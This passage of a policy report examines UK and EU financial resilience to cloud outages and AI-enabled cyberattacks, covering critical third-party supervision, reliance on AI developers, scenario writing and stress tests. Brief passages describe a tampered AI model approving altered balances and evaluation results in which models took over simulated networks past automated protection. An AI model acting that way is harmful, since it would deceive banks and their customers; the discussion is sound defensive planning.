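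The cloud outage of 20 October 2025 began in Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in Virginia. Two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service that many other AWS services relied on. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the dependent services had fallen behind or failed, and AWS needed about 15 hours to return everything to normal. In Britain the disruption lasted from before 8 a.m. until late evening and affected customers of Lloyds Bank and Halifax, as well as the tax authority's website. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as evidence of how deeply UK finance depends on a few suppliers. A bank that relied wholly on the affected services would have recovered within a 24-hour tolerance, but with only about an hour left to make the day's payments by midnight.

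Exactly a year later, a Google Cloud failure disrupted several UK banks. It started at 6:08 a.m. GMT, according to Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026). AFP's *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks* (2026) reports that customers of the digital bank Revolut had trouble withdrawing cash, making transfers and topping up cards. A power failure at a London data centre caused the outage, which affected online services across Europe, including in Switzerland, where Revolut has 1.3 million customers (Netzwoche's *Störung bei Google Cloud beeinträchtigt zahlreiche Dienste in der Schweiz und Europa* (2026)).

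Cash is a weak fallback for customers who keep none at home, because withdrawing it may depend on the same cloud supplier as electronic payments.

### Supervising the suppliers directly

Holding a bank responsible for its suppliers' failures works when the bank can choose another supplier or insist on better terms. A single bank has little leverage over a cloud company that serves thousands of others, and it has no way to find out how many of them would also fail if the cloud company did.

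The FPC had been monitoring the risk since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate a supplier as a critical third party, which allows the Bank, the PRA and the FCA to supervise the resilience of the services it sells to finance. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the first designations came 18 months later. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the four companies that regulators have overseen since 13 July 2026: the European or UK arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

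According to Verdict, a designated company must test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents. It must also map the resources behind its services to the financial sector, within a year of designation, and set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service. This level is close to an impact tolerance for a shared supplier. As with banks, though, the company sets the level itself and saves money by tolerating more disruption. Regulators can demand information, order investigations and give directions. They cannot fine a provider, but they can censure it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict its business with financial firms. That threat is not very credible, because banning a cloud company on which half the sector depends would cause the disruption the regime exists to prevent.

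The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers a wider range of suppliers than the UK regime. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and submit it to the authorities. European supervisors used the registers to designate 19 critical providers in November 2025. Besides the groups on the UK list, they include IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, several telecoms and data centre companies, and consultancies that run banks' computer systems. Supervisors can inspect these providers and issue non-binding recommendations. A provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. National authorities can also tell banks to stop using it. Mayer Brown's *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers* describes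 how EU and UK regulators plan to work together on the companies they both supervise.

The registers are probably the closest thing any financial regulator has to a combined map. They record contracts, so they can show that 300 banks use one cloud company, but not how that company's own services depend on each other. For example, they would not show that AWS's other services needed one database in Virginia.

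The main gap in the UK regime is that its list of suppliers is short. Of the three cases above, it would have covered only the cloud outages. ION and CrowdStrike are not on the list, nor were they among the EU's 19 designated providers. In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England considers smaller shared suppliers a likely channel for AI-enabled disruption, and asks what resilience authorities should expect of technology companies below the designation threshold. Adding many more suppliers would spread supervisors thinly, but attackers can use a short list to find suppliers that are not supervised under the regime. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes the designations as a rolling programme, so the list will probably grow.

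The regime also covers only finance. It requires AWS to consider what its failure would do to UK banks, but not what it would do to hospitals or water companies that use the same data centres. A societal tolerance would need a list of critical suppliers that spans sectors, because a supplier that is moderately important to five sectors may be critical to the country even if it isn't critical to any one of them.

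### Relying on the same AI developers

Defenders have begun to depend on another group of shared suppliers, the companies that develop the strongest AI models. The Bank's July report warned that if firms rely on a handful of these companies to find and fix weaknesses, that reliance could become a new form of concentration risk.

Financial firms already use outside AI widely. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms consider highly material, up from 35% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, compared with 73% in the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), although the two surveys had different respondents. In Cambridge Judge Business School's international survey, *2026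 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. None of these figures separates AI used in cyber defence from AI used for other purposes.

Suppose the retail bank uses AI agents to check its restored account balances after an attack, and this has cut that stage of the rebuild from 14 hours to six. The plan that cleared every waiting payment by hour 22 depends on the shorter time. If the developer's service fails on the same day as the attack, the bank finishes at hour 30, six hours over its limit. The bank's own test would have missed this problem unless it was run with the agents switched off.

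A compromised developer would be worse, because the bank might not notice. An attacker who could tamper with the model might make it approve altered balances, and the bank would then restart on time with false data. The agents may also need extensive access to the bank's systems, which would give attackers much the same way into every bank that used them. Firms are poorly placed to spot such tampering. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that firms have limited visibility of how models are designed, when developers update them and how their performance changes.

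A developer might also withdraw access deliberately. Defensive work can look like an attack because both involve probing systems for flaws, so a developer's safeguards might suspend a bank's account during an incident. A government might restrict exports of the strongest models, or a developer might pull a model it found unsafe. Such a loss could last for weeks, far beyond any bank's tolerance. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers would not lose access in these ways.

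Signing up with a second developer would help less than it seems. If the largest developer failed, its customers would all turn to the others at once. Members of the Bank's consortium have discussed whether concentrated computing capacity would limit firms' ability to respond to such a failure. The developers also share suppliers. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by a Microsoft outage in November.

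A better fallback for many tasks would be an open-weight model on the bank's own machines. It would be some months behind the strongest models, but comparing two sets of balances does not require them, and no outside failure or change of policy could remove it. The bank would need staff who could run it and would have to check that nobody had tampered with it. For work that does need the strongest models, such as keeping pace with an attacker who is using one, there may be no adequate substitute. The bank should set out in advance which services it would suspend if it lost access to those models.

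For now, losing access to an AI developer's models would mostly slow staff down. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that answered the survey's detailed questions had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Firms expect the dependence to deepen. Wraight reports that 40% of respondents rate critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expect to do so within three years.

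In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. By late November the four cloud companies were still the only ones designated. Many firms use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through one of those clouds, so regulators can ask whether the cloud service is resilient, but they have no equivalent power over the company that trains the model and decides who may use it.

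### Whether AI can draw the maps

AI could also make mapping easier. Much of the work is reading contracts, software configurations and network records to find suppliers they have in common, which models can do quickly and cheaply. An agent could redraw a map after every software change, whereas the rules require an update only yearly or after a significant change. The flaw a model found in AISI's own platform suggests models can also spot connections that a routine human review would miss.

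The gains should be largest inside a firm, where the records exist and the firm can open them. They will be much smaller for its suppliers, because a model, like an auditor, needs a supplier's permission to read its configuration files. Without permission, the model could often guess at some of the supplier's dependencies, since technical traces on the internet reveal which cloud company hosts a website. Other dependencies would not be in any file, such as the firm's reliance on one engineer who is about to retire and is the only person who understands the payment software.

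AI-drawn maps could also contain mistakes that are hard to detect. An invented dependency wastes a little staff time, but a missing one may go unnoticed until it fails, and a tidy, detailed map may discourage staff from looking further. If most banks used the same model, they might all miss the same dependencies. A firm can check its map against what stopped during its last few outages, which takes little work and does not rely on the model.

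Cheaper mapping would make it practical for a regulator to combine many firms' maps, if firms used a common format and suppliers had to contribute. The combined map would be very useful to an attacker. An AI system that obtained it could pick the small software company whose failure would stop the most payments, without exploring any bank's network. A regulator could reduce the danger by asking firms to report only the suppliers behind their most important services and the fallbacks they count on, and by storing the combined map on computers with no outside connection. That smaller map would still have shown that ten banks had hired the same recovery company.

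## Writing severe but plausible scenarios for AI attacks

Once a firm has mapped a service's dependencies, staff design a test by deciding which ones to remove and for how long. UK regulators call the result a severe but plausible scenario, meaning a serious disruption, short of the extreme or implausible, in which the firm must stay within its tolerance. Firms write these scenarios themselves, so a firm that fails to imagine serious disruptions can still pass its own tests.

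### What the rules ask for

The PRA suggests that firms start from past incidents and near misses, including those in other sectors and countries. They can then make a scenario harsher by removing more resources or by making one unavailable for longer. The retail bank's ransomware scenario becomes harsher if the log-in company also fails, and harsher still if that company stays down for four days. The PRA expects firms to move to more severe scenarios as their resilience improves, and to write down the assumptions behind each one.

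The PRA does not want firms to spend much time comparing how likely different incidents are. But a firm still needs some rough judgement of likelihood to separate plausible events from implausible ones.

Firms should also test scenarios in which they expect to miss their tolerance. The board then judges whether failing in that case is acceptable and must be able to explain its reasoning to supervisors. The firm lists these cases in its self-assessment. This testing rule is probably the most useful of the scenario rules for AI attacks, because a firm can study an attack that nobody has seen yet without promising to withstand it.

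### Losing power, transport or telecoms

The PRA considers it disproportionate to require firms to stay within their tolerances in circumstances that are "beyond severe or implausible", which for some firms include the loss of power, transport or telecoms. Firms must still identify and report such cases, but they have less reason to spend money preparing for them.

This allowance makes sense for accidents, but an attacker can choose the weakest route. If a region's banks are well defended and its power company is not, someone who wants to stop payments may do better to attack the power company. The allowance then excuses the banks in the case the attacker has chosen. The Bank of England warned in July that disruption in energy and telecoms could quickly spread to the financial system.

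Government planners treat such losses as plausible enough to prepare for. The worst case in the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry on electricity, from an earlier edition of the national risk register, was a malicious attack that shuts down the whole national transmission system. Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, and after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, ministers said in the UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report* response that the likelihood of a total failure remained low. However, ordinary planning does cover longer regional losses. The worst case for river flooding in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes several weeks without electricity and telecommunications in a large urban area.

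If every sector had the same allowance, a bank could blame its failure on the phone company, the phone company could blame the power company, and the power company could blame the phone company because its engineers had no phone service. All three would be excused while the public went without their services.

A government could break the circle by replacing the general allowance with a number. For example, it could require the power company to restore supply to any region within 36 hours. Banks and phone companies would then have to cope without mains power for 36 hours, and the allowance would apply only after that. Each organisation would know what to prepare for, and if the power company lengthened its limit, the others would notice that they had to prepare for a longer outage.

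### Judging plausibility with little history

A firm planning for AI attackers has little more to draw on than the Hugging Face intrusion, one espionage campaign and the NCSC's account of this autumn's attacks, whereas a water company planning for floods can consult decades of rainfall records. The firm would struggle to find a documented case of an AI system stopping a bank's payments for a whole day.

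Past incidents are a good guide to how long repairs would take, because the time needed to rebuild a system depends mainly on the damage, whoever caused it. The week that ION's clients spent disconnected and the six days of repairs after the CrowdStrike update are therefore reasonable starting points for an AI attack. Past incidents are a much weaker guide to how many firms an attacker could hit at once, how soon it would return and how much warning anyone would get. A sensible scenario keeps the recorded repair times and makes those other assumptions more severe than anything on record.

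How much higher depends on forecasts of AI, and recent forecasts have been too low. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 it had revised the doubling time to about four months for the period since 2023. Over the 14 months to May 2026, the older estimate implies a fourfold increase and the newer one roughly an elevenfold increase. The newest models exceeded METR's projections again, and the Bank noted in July that AI had overcome several limits sooner than many experts expected.

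*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (ESRB, 2026) notes that models released at the end of 2025 completed, on average, only 34% of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A bank that wrote in December 2025 that no AI system could take over a company network by itself would have had good evidence for this. By April 2026 the evidence had changed, possibly before the bank had run its test.

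Assumptions about warning time go out of date in the same way. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish, and attackers have needed more time after that to build a working attack. According to the ESRB, leading models can reportedly shorten this whole sequence to much less than a day, partly because they can work out the flaw from the fix. A scenario that gives the bank two weeks to install an urgent fix is therefore out of date, even if its description of the damage is still accurate.

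### The Bank of England's three futures

In July 2026 the Bank set out three possible futures for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They differ in how fast AI's ability to attack improves, how soon malicious groups obtain it, and how quickly defenders adapt.

| Future | Attackers | Defenders | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders stay ahead | AI gains few new abilities to attack, and these spread slowly | Find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them | Outages caused by constant repairs, and reliance on a few AI developers |
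| Disruption through shared suppliers | AI improves but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets by itself | Large firms adapt, while many smaller ones lag behind | One supplier, software component or utility fails and affects many firms |
| Growing backlog of unfixed flaws | AI improves rapidly and spreads through leaks or open-weight models | Adapt too slowly, so known flaws pile up | Attackers exploit the same flaws at several firms at once and cause a system-wide event |

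Outages from rushed repairs increase in all three futures. In the shared-supplier future, a supplier might cause disruption by shutting itself down as a precaution, even if no attack succeeds. In the backlog future, firms might have to install fixes before testing them properly, and confidence in the financial system could fall simply because nobody could tell how far the damage extended.

Events since July make it harder to believe that defenders will stay ahead. In November the Bank of England reported further growth in AI capabilities, especially in agents and open-weight models. Firms have told the FCA that the discovery of flaws is accelerating faster than their ability to respond. The evidence for a future in which unfixed flaws pile up is weaker, since this autumn's attacks mostly used old weaknesses rather than newly disclosed ones.

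Firms should probably treat the shared-supplier future as the minimum their scenarios have to cover, and use the backlog future for tests they expect to fail. They have to turn either future into a scenario themselves, because the Bank's descriptions do not specify which service stops or for how many hours. For the retail bank, the shared-supplier future might mean that it and nine other banks lose cloud company A for three days.

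The Bank wants firms to keep using severe but plausible scenarios, but it says frontier AI "may move the bar" for them by making faster, larger and more correlated disruption more credible. A scenario that was severe enough in 2025 may therefore be too mild now, even if nothing at the firm has changed. As chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created to watch for cross-border risks, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, asked firms and technology providers to prepare for more severe scenarios in which many firms or their shared technology fail at the same time.

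The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter. Firms seem to accept the need for one. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high effect on their risks within two years. The test is exploratory, and the large firms the Bank invites can decline to take part.

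The testing is also slow. The Bank of England launched the 2026 test, on the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers, in April 2026 and expects to publish the findings in summer 2027. If the 2027 test takes as long, its findings will appear in summer 2028, about 15 months after launch. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that AI can complete would grow about ninefold over that period. Any description of what the attacker can do would then be badly out of date, though outages would not necessarily be nine times longer. A scenario that fixed the damage, such as the loss of all connected backups at five banks, would stay useful for longer.

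The Bank is also considering AI as a topic for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, a separate exercise that tests financial markets. The Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that officials have not yet decided.

### The reasonable worst case

Outside finance, British planners use the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials write one for each risk in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment. Experts from industry, universities, charities and local bodies then challenge the drafts, which helps to prevent groupthink and is more outside review than most banks' scenarios get.

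The government assesses the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats change faster, but even two years is a long time for AI.

The recovery times in the UK's National Risk Register are far longer than any bank's tolerance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, recovery from an attack on a data centre could take days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years. After a destructive attack on a water company, major disruption could last several months. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* describes a worst case for finance in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives, restoration could take years, and people who no longer trust their account balances withdraw their money.

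A bank with a 24-hour limit can use a scenario of disruption lasting years for planning what to do after the limit has passed, but not as an ordinary pass-or-fail test. For example, it can agree in advance who would pay customers' wages and from which records. Planners outside finance have a vivid worst case but no limit to compare it with, so they cannot tell whether their preparations are good enough.

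The register is also less suited to several disasters at once. Of its 95 risks, 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), officials are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks whenever they update the assessment. *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, by Kane, Webber and colleagues, could serve as a model for writing linked scenarios. It follows a hypothetical enemy campaign against the United States through several phases, groups infrastructure into seven classes, and shows how an attack on any one can do outsized damage through its links to the others.

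### Describing effects instead of attackers

In its 2023 work on systemic limits, the ESRB favoured scenarios that describe an incident's impact rather than its technical cause. This suits AI attacks well because their technical causes change faster than their impacts.

The ESRB's three July 2026 scenarios instead each begin with an attacker, a motive and a set of targets. The ESRB offers them as illustrations, without suggesting how likely they are. In the mildest, criminals rob smaller banks and cryptoasset firms, and customers move their money to larger banks. In another, foreign intelligence services gain long-term access to large banks and financial authorities and steal information. In the most severe, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information, then leaks its AI model so that others can join in.

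Intelligence agencies in that last scenario know that the state has the model, but wrongly expect it to attack defence, energy and water. A bank that used the same forecast to choose its scenarios would have prepared for a power failure but not for an attack on the payment system. If it had built its scenarios around the loss of payments instead, the wrong forecast would not have mattered.

A scenario that describes only an attack's effects can miss important dangers. The spies the ESRB describes would not interrupt any service, so such a scenario would miss them, as impact tolerances do. A list of outages also omits things engineers need to know about an attacker, particularly whether it is still inside and can reach the backups. Scenario writers can usually restate these details as effects, for example by replacing "the attacker is still present" with "the restored ledger fails again six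 hours after restart".

### Working backwards from the limit

In reverse stress testing, staff assume that the firm has missed its tolerance and work backwards to find what could have caused this. The PRA's rule about testing cases that a firm expects to fail is similar, but it does not tell firms to start from the failure.

Under the retail bank's recovery plan, the last waiting payment clears at hour 22, two hours inside the 24-hour tolerance, so a delay of more than two hours would breach it.

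| What goes wrong | Last payment leaves at hour |
|---|---|
| The software sends 100,000 payments an hour instead of 150,000 | 25 |
| Staff take one hour longer to decide, and the ledger takes two hours longer | 25 |
| Checking balances takes four hours longer because records conflict | 26 |
| The contractor's engineers are busy elsewhere, so each rebuilding stage takes half as long again | 29 |

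The main benefit of the method is that it produces scenarios like these, which do not look like catastrophes. A bank that wrote its scenarios by imagining dramatic attacks might never have considered a payment system that runs one third slower than usual.

The list also depends on the bank's recovery plan, not on the state of AI. When a developer releases a stronger model, the same four problems still break the limit, and staff only have to reconsider which ones an attacker could now cause. In 2024 the bank might have thought it implausible that its contractor would be busy with nine other victims. Given this year's evidence of cheap, simultaneous attacks, the bank should add that case to those it has to survive.

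In reverse stress testing, staff can only find failures that involve something on their map, so a bank that left the log-in company off the map will miss that company's failure with this method too. And since staff can always find some combination of events that breaks the limit, a board cannot use the method to decide when to stop spending.

### A regional scenario

A scenario for a whole region can combine these methods. Suppose the disruption begins at 5 p.m. on a winter weekday in a region of two million people. The table gives the share of people who have each service, averaged over the region. All figures are illustrative.

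| Hours | Power | Phone or internet | Can pay for essentials | State of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 5% | 80% | 50% | Only buildings with generators have power, and phone masts run on batteries |
| 4–30 | 5% | 20% | 25% | Most mast batteries are empty, and cash is the main way to pay |
| 30–48 | 50% | 45% | 50% | Power returns district by district, but some phone equipment needs a repair visit |
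| 48–60 | 100% | 75% | 75% | Shops and cash machines reconnect |
| 60–90 | 100% | 100% | 97% | One bank cannot trust some of its records and freezes those accounts |
| 90–100 | 50% | 60% | 60% | Power fails again in half the region |

The order follows official planning, in which a power cut quickly brings down water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. In the *Regional failure of the electricity network* entry of an earlier register, the Cabinet Office warned that such a failure could affect millions of people, but attributed it to causes like storms. An AI attack could add the frozen accounts and the second power cut, which are less likely in a storm. Since the table doesn't specify an attacker, software flaw or method of entry, a government could publish it without helping anyone carry out the attack.

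Under the example societal tolerance for payments, the share of people who can pay may stay below 80% for at most 12 hours at a time and 24 hours in any eight weeks. In this scenario, the share stays below 80% for the first 60 hours and later for another ten. The region exceeds the 12-hour limit at 5 a.m., 18 hours before power returns anywhere.

Faster recovery by the banks would not have helped, as their computers could still be working in another city. To meet the limit, the authorities would need a way for people to buy food and medicine without mains power or phones, such as shops with generators, cards that work offline and cash delivered by van. If these arrangements reached 80% of people by hour 10, then lapsed and took another ten hours to set up after the second power cut, the total would be 20 hours and the region would stay within both limits. A third power cut within the eight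 weeks would take the total to 30 hours and break the cumulative limit.

Several figures in the table are uncertain, and the writers should say so instead of settling on one value:

- Power might return after 12 hours or after seven days. Planners could run the exercise with both, as well as with the 30 hours in the table, and expect to fail the seven-day version.
- Engineers may need phones to restart the power network. If the lack of phones slows their work by half, the first districts wait until hour 45 and the last until hour 72, which in turn delays the phones.
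- Generators need fuel, and fuel stations need power. The 5% with electricity may shrink after the first day.
- Neighbouring regions could send engineers and cash, unless the attack has hit them too.

Planners could ask operators how long phone mast batteries last and how much fuel hospitals hold. They cannot find out whether an attacker would strike a second time, so the scenario should include a second attack.

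### When to rewrite a scenario

The PRA expects firms to consider how their environment is changing when they plan their tests, but it doesn't name any events that should make them revise a scenario. A yearly review would be too slow for assumptions about AI, and rewriting every scenario after each model release would overload staff. A better rule would specify which events should prompt firms to revise which assumptions.

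| Event | Assumption to check |
|---|---|
| An AI model takes over a test network that has active defenders | How much warning staff get, and whether they can interrupt the attack |
| An open-weight model matches a result that only closed models had achieved | How many firms attackers hit at the same time |
| A real attack in any sector stops a service for longer than the scenario does | How long each resource stays unavailable |
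| The firm's backlog of serious unfixed flaws doubles within three months | How many of its systems fail together |
| An important supplier changes, or several firms adopt the same one | Which resources fail |
| Six months pass without any of these | All of them, briefly |

AISI's Zero Energy result, in which models got past automated protection but faced no human defenders, shows how this rule would work. A bank whose scenario relied on its security software to stop the intruder would have to change the scenario. A bank that relied on its night-shift analysts could keep its scenario, noting that the assumption had not yet been tested. The regional scenario would not change, because it already starts with the power off.

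Thousands of firms should not each have to follow AI research. AISI and the NCSC could jointly announce when a capability event had occurred, and regulators could give firms 30 days to check the affected assumption. Firms would repeat the full test only if the new figure might change the result. AISI already publishes many of its results, so the main addition would be an agreed list of which results count as capability events.

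### Keeping the rule affordable

Firms can reasonably object that the duty to stay within tolerance has no natural end. If AI keeps improving, and each improvement makes a harsher scenario plausible, the duty grows every few months while the firm's income does not. The burden would fall hardest on small firms, since much of the cost is fixed. An isolated backup that costs £2 million a year takes 0.1% of the income of a bank that earns £2 billion, but 4% of the income of one that earns £50 million. The FPC has noted that the cost of cyber resilience can be a significant barrier to smaller firms' growth.

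The damage an attacker can do to any one firm has a ceiling, so the objection applies less to damage than to attackers' abilities. The worst an intruder can do to the retail bank's computers is to destroy or corrupt everything it can reach. A bank that can rebuild on empty machines from a copy kept out of reach is prepared for that, however capable the intruder is. Both the Bank and the Financial Stability Board have drawn attention to this kind of "bare metal" recovery. Better AI makes total loss more likely but not more severe, so the cost of preparing for a single total loss does not keep rising with each new model.

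The number of firms that fail together keeps growing, and so does the frequency of failures. No single firm can afford to solve that, and the rules should not require it to. It would be reasonable to make each firm responsible for recovering from the total loss of its own systems, including one repeat attack during the recovery, and to make the authorities responsible for what happens when many firms fail at once or a region loses power. The Bank has raised the option of a stand-in facility that delivers a minimum level of service, and small firms could share the cost of one. The facility would then become a shared dependency that an attacker might target, so it would need its own tolerance and scenarios.

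Some firms will still be unable to pass. A bank that runs its ledger on forty-year-old software may not be able to rebuild it on empty machines within 24 hours, however much it spends. It should report that it fails that scenario, so that its supervisors can decide whether to offer it the stand-in service or make it replace the software.

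## Testing whether services recover in time

A scenario describes what has broken, and a test should show how long a firm needs to fix it. Some tests give much weaker evidence than others. The retail bank's managers might agree in a discussion that they could rebuild the payment software within 24 hours, but its engineers needed 40 hours when they rehearsed the rebuild in a simulation.

### What each kind of test can prove

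| Test | What happens | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper exercise | Managers talk through a scenario | Whether people know their roles, and whether the plan has obvious gaps | Whether the plan works, and how long it takes |
| Simulation | Engineers carry out the rebuild on a copy of the systems | How long that rebuild takes | Whether the real systems behave like the copy |
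| Live-system test | Staff switch the real service to its backup | Whether the backup can serve real customers | Recovery from damage too dangerous to cause on purpose |
| Threat-led penetration test | Hired testers attack the live network | Whether intruders can get in, and whether staff notice | Usually, recovery |
| Sector-wide exercise | Firms and authorities act out a crisis over a day or two | Whether organisations can coordinate under pressure | Slow work, such as rebuilding and checking records |
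| Cyber stress test | Firms work through one scenario over several months | How each firm would respond, and often how that affects others | Whether the firms' recovery times are right |

In the UK, hired testers attack financial firms under CBEST, a programme that regulators have run since 2014. The testers work in live corporate environments, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024), and use threat intelligence to decide which attackers to imitate. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act provides for similar tests, which authorities organise under the TIBER-EU framework.

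Both programmes mainly test whether a firm can keep intruders out or detect them. The ESRB regards this as one of three layers of defence, alongside the firm's ability to respond and recover and the authorities' ability to coordinate. It noted in 2023 that threat-led tests do not typically cover recovery.

The CBEST results are still useful for finding weak defences. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that in 2025 UK regulators continued to find gaps in firms' basic defences, the kind of weakness that this autumn's AI-assisted attackers exploited. But an impact tolerance assumes that the defences have failed, and a bank could stop every CBEST tester without knowing how long it would need to rebuild its ledger.

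The UK's sector-wide exercise, SIMEX, takes place every two years. According to the Bank of England, the 2022 exercise lasted two days and simulated how the sector would respond if one of the world's most important banks could no longer operate. Such exercises put people under realistic pressure, but they end before anyone has to check nine days of records. Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, ran a test with the country's financial supervisor. *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026), its report on that test, contrasts these "fast" tests with "slow" ones, in which participants can try an approach, think about what went wrong and try again. Slow tests take so much staff time that authorities can't repeat them often.

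Cyber stress tests are the closest thing regulators have to a test of tolerances across many firms, though most are slow. The authorities assume that an attack has succeeded and ask firms how they would keep going and recover, as Baudino (2026) explains in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*. Ordinary bank stress tests instead estimate how much money a bank would lose in a recession.

### What the stress tests have found

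| Test | Participants | Scenario | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2022 | Large and smaller firms, by invitation | Attackers alter payee details to redirect retail payments | Paying on time may be impossible or harmful |
| Denmark, 2023 | Four banks and three data centres | Wrong sums appear in accounts, then a supplier fails for at least a week | Firms should be cautious when they estimate recovery times |
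| European Central Bank (ECB), 2024 | 109 banks, 28 of which faced closer checks | Attackers damage the databases of each bank's core systems | Banks have recovery plans, but these need improvement |
| UK, 2024 | Providers and users of wholesale services, by invitation | A suspected attack disrupts the settlement of transactions | Some firms would stop processing altogether |
| Denmark, 2025 | 11 banks, data centres and other firms | Attackers alter securities data for weeks before anyone notices | No firm could restore the market alone |
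| UK, 2026 | Still running | A cloud provider and other suppliers fail | Due in summer 2027 |

The UK's 2022 test was the hardest on the payments tolerance, the FPC's expectation that firms complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023), a letter to firms from two Bank of England directors, describes an attacker who, with an insider's help, changes payee details at two firms at once, so that customers' payments go to the wrong accounts. Staff confirm the attack outside business hours. The payment systems run throughout, so the scenario is an integrity failure rather than an outage.

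This test led the FPC to revise its tolerance to allow for cases in which paying on time would be impossible or do more harm than waiting. A late wage payment can still arrive the next day, but if a bank sends the wages to a thief, it has to find the money again and may not recover what was stolen. Neither the letter nor the Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record March 2023* (2023) gives the number of participants that would have missed the deadline.

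The delay is tolerable only if customers can manage in the meantime. Breeden and Mackinnon suggested emergency cash and larger overdrafts, and wanted firms to agree on common terms so that differences between banks would not confuse customers. They also asked firms to practise sending payments through alternative systems and to check that those systems had enough capacity. Industry committees might not be able to meet and decide quickly enough at night or at a weekend, so the letter encouraged firms to agree in advance who could decide for them. An AI-enabled attack that began on a Friday evening would make that advice more urgent.

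In the 2024 test, participants had to decide whether to keep operating while unsure of their data. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that some chose to process no transactions. Some thought continuing would make their records harder to reconcile. Others believed that the duty to treat customers fairly stopped them from putting urgent payments first, a misreading that the FCA later corrected.

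A firm that stops everything simplifies its own clean-up but leaves its counterparties without money they were expecting. Firms face a similar choice about whether to disconnect from a market infrastructure, such as a payment or settlement system, that an attacker may have compromised. The Bank encouraged them to explore whether they could keep a reduced connection. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, participants had mature ways of modelling scenarios but lacked a comprehensive understanding of the FPC's tolerance, even though it was by then three years old and their plans are collectively supposed to meet it.

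Denmark's 2025 test looked most closely at how to decide when to reopen. In the scenario, attackers had gradually altered trading data over several weeks, so the backups were suspect too. GRC Report's *Danish Cyber Stress Test Spurs New Financial Sector Resilience Measures* describes how doubt about who owned which securities forced participants to suspend settlement and trading. Each firm held part of the information needed to restore the records and had its own view of when its part was ready. Danmarks Nationalbank concluded that recovery might have to happen in stages, and that firms decide faster and better if they have already agreed on how to reopen. It also observed that most contingency plans assume the rest of the sector is working normally.

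The ECB's test could not have exposed this problem, because each bank assumed that only its own systems had failed. The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks' strengths and gaps* lists what banks had to show, including that they could restore backed-up data and get the affected areas running again. ECB (2024) gives the scale of the test, and Baudino adds that supervisors visited a smaller group of 28 banks to check their answers. These visits make the ECB's evidence about individual banks stronger than the UK's, but its published conclusion was only that banks had recovery frameworks that needed improvement.

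The Bank of England says the UK's 2026 stress test of a cloud failure has the same theme as this year's SIMEX exercise. The pairing makes sense because the exercise can test firms' first decisions under pressure, while the stress test can follow the consequences over months.

### Rebuilding a service after an attack

Recovery from a deliberate attack has five stages, and any of them can take far longer than a plan allows.

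Engineers first have to detect what the attacker changed. They can compare the ledger with records that the attacker could not reach, such as those of the national payment network. They need to compare every balance, because an attacker who moves £500 between customers' accounts leaves the total unchanged. Even this would miss the 2022 scenario, in which the attacker changed payee details and no balance was wrong until the money left.

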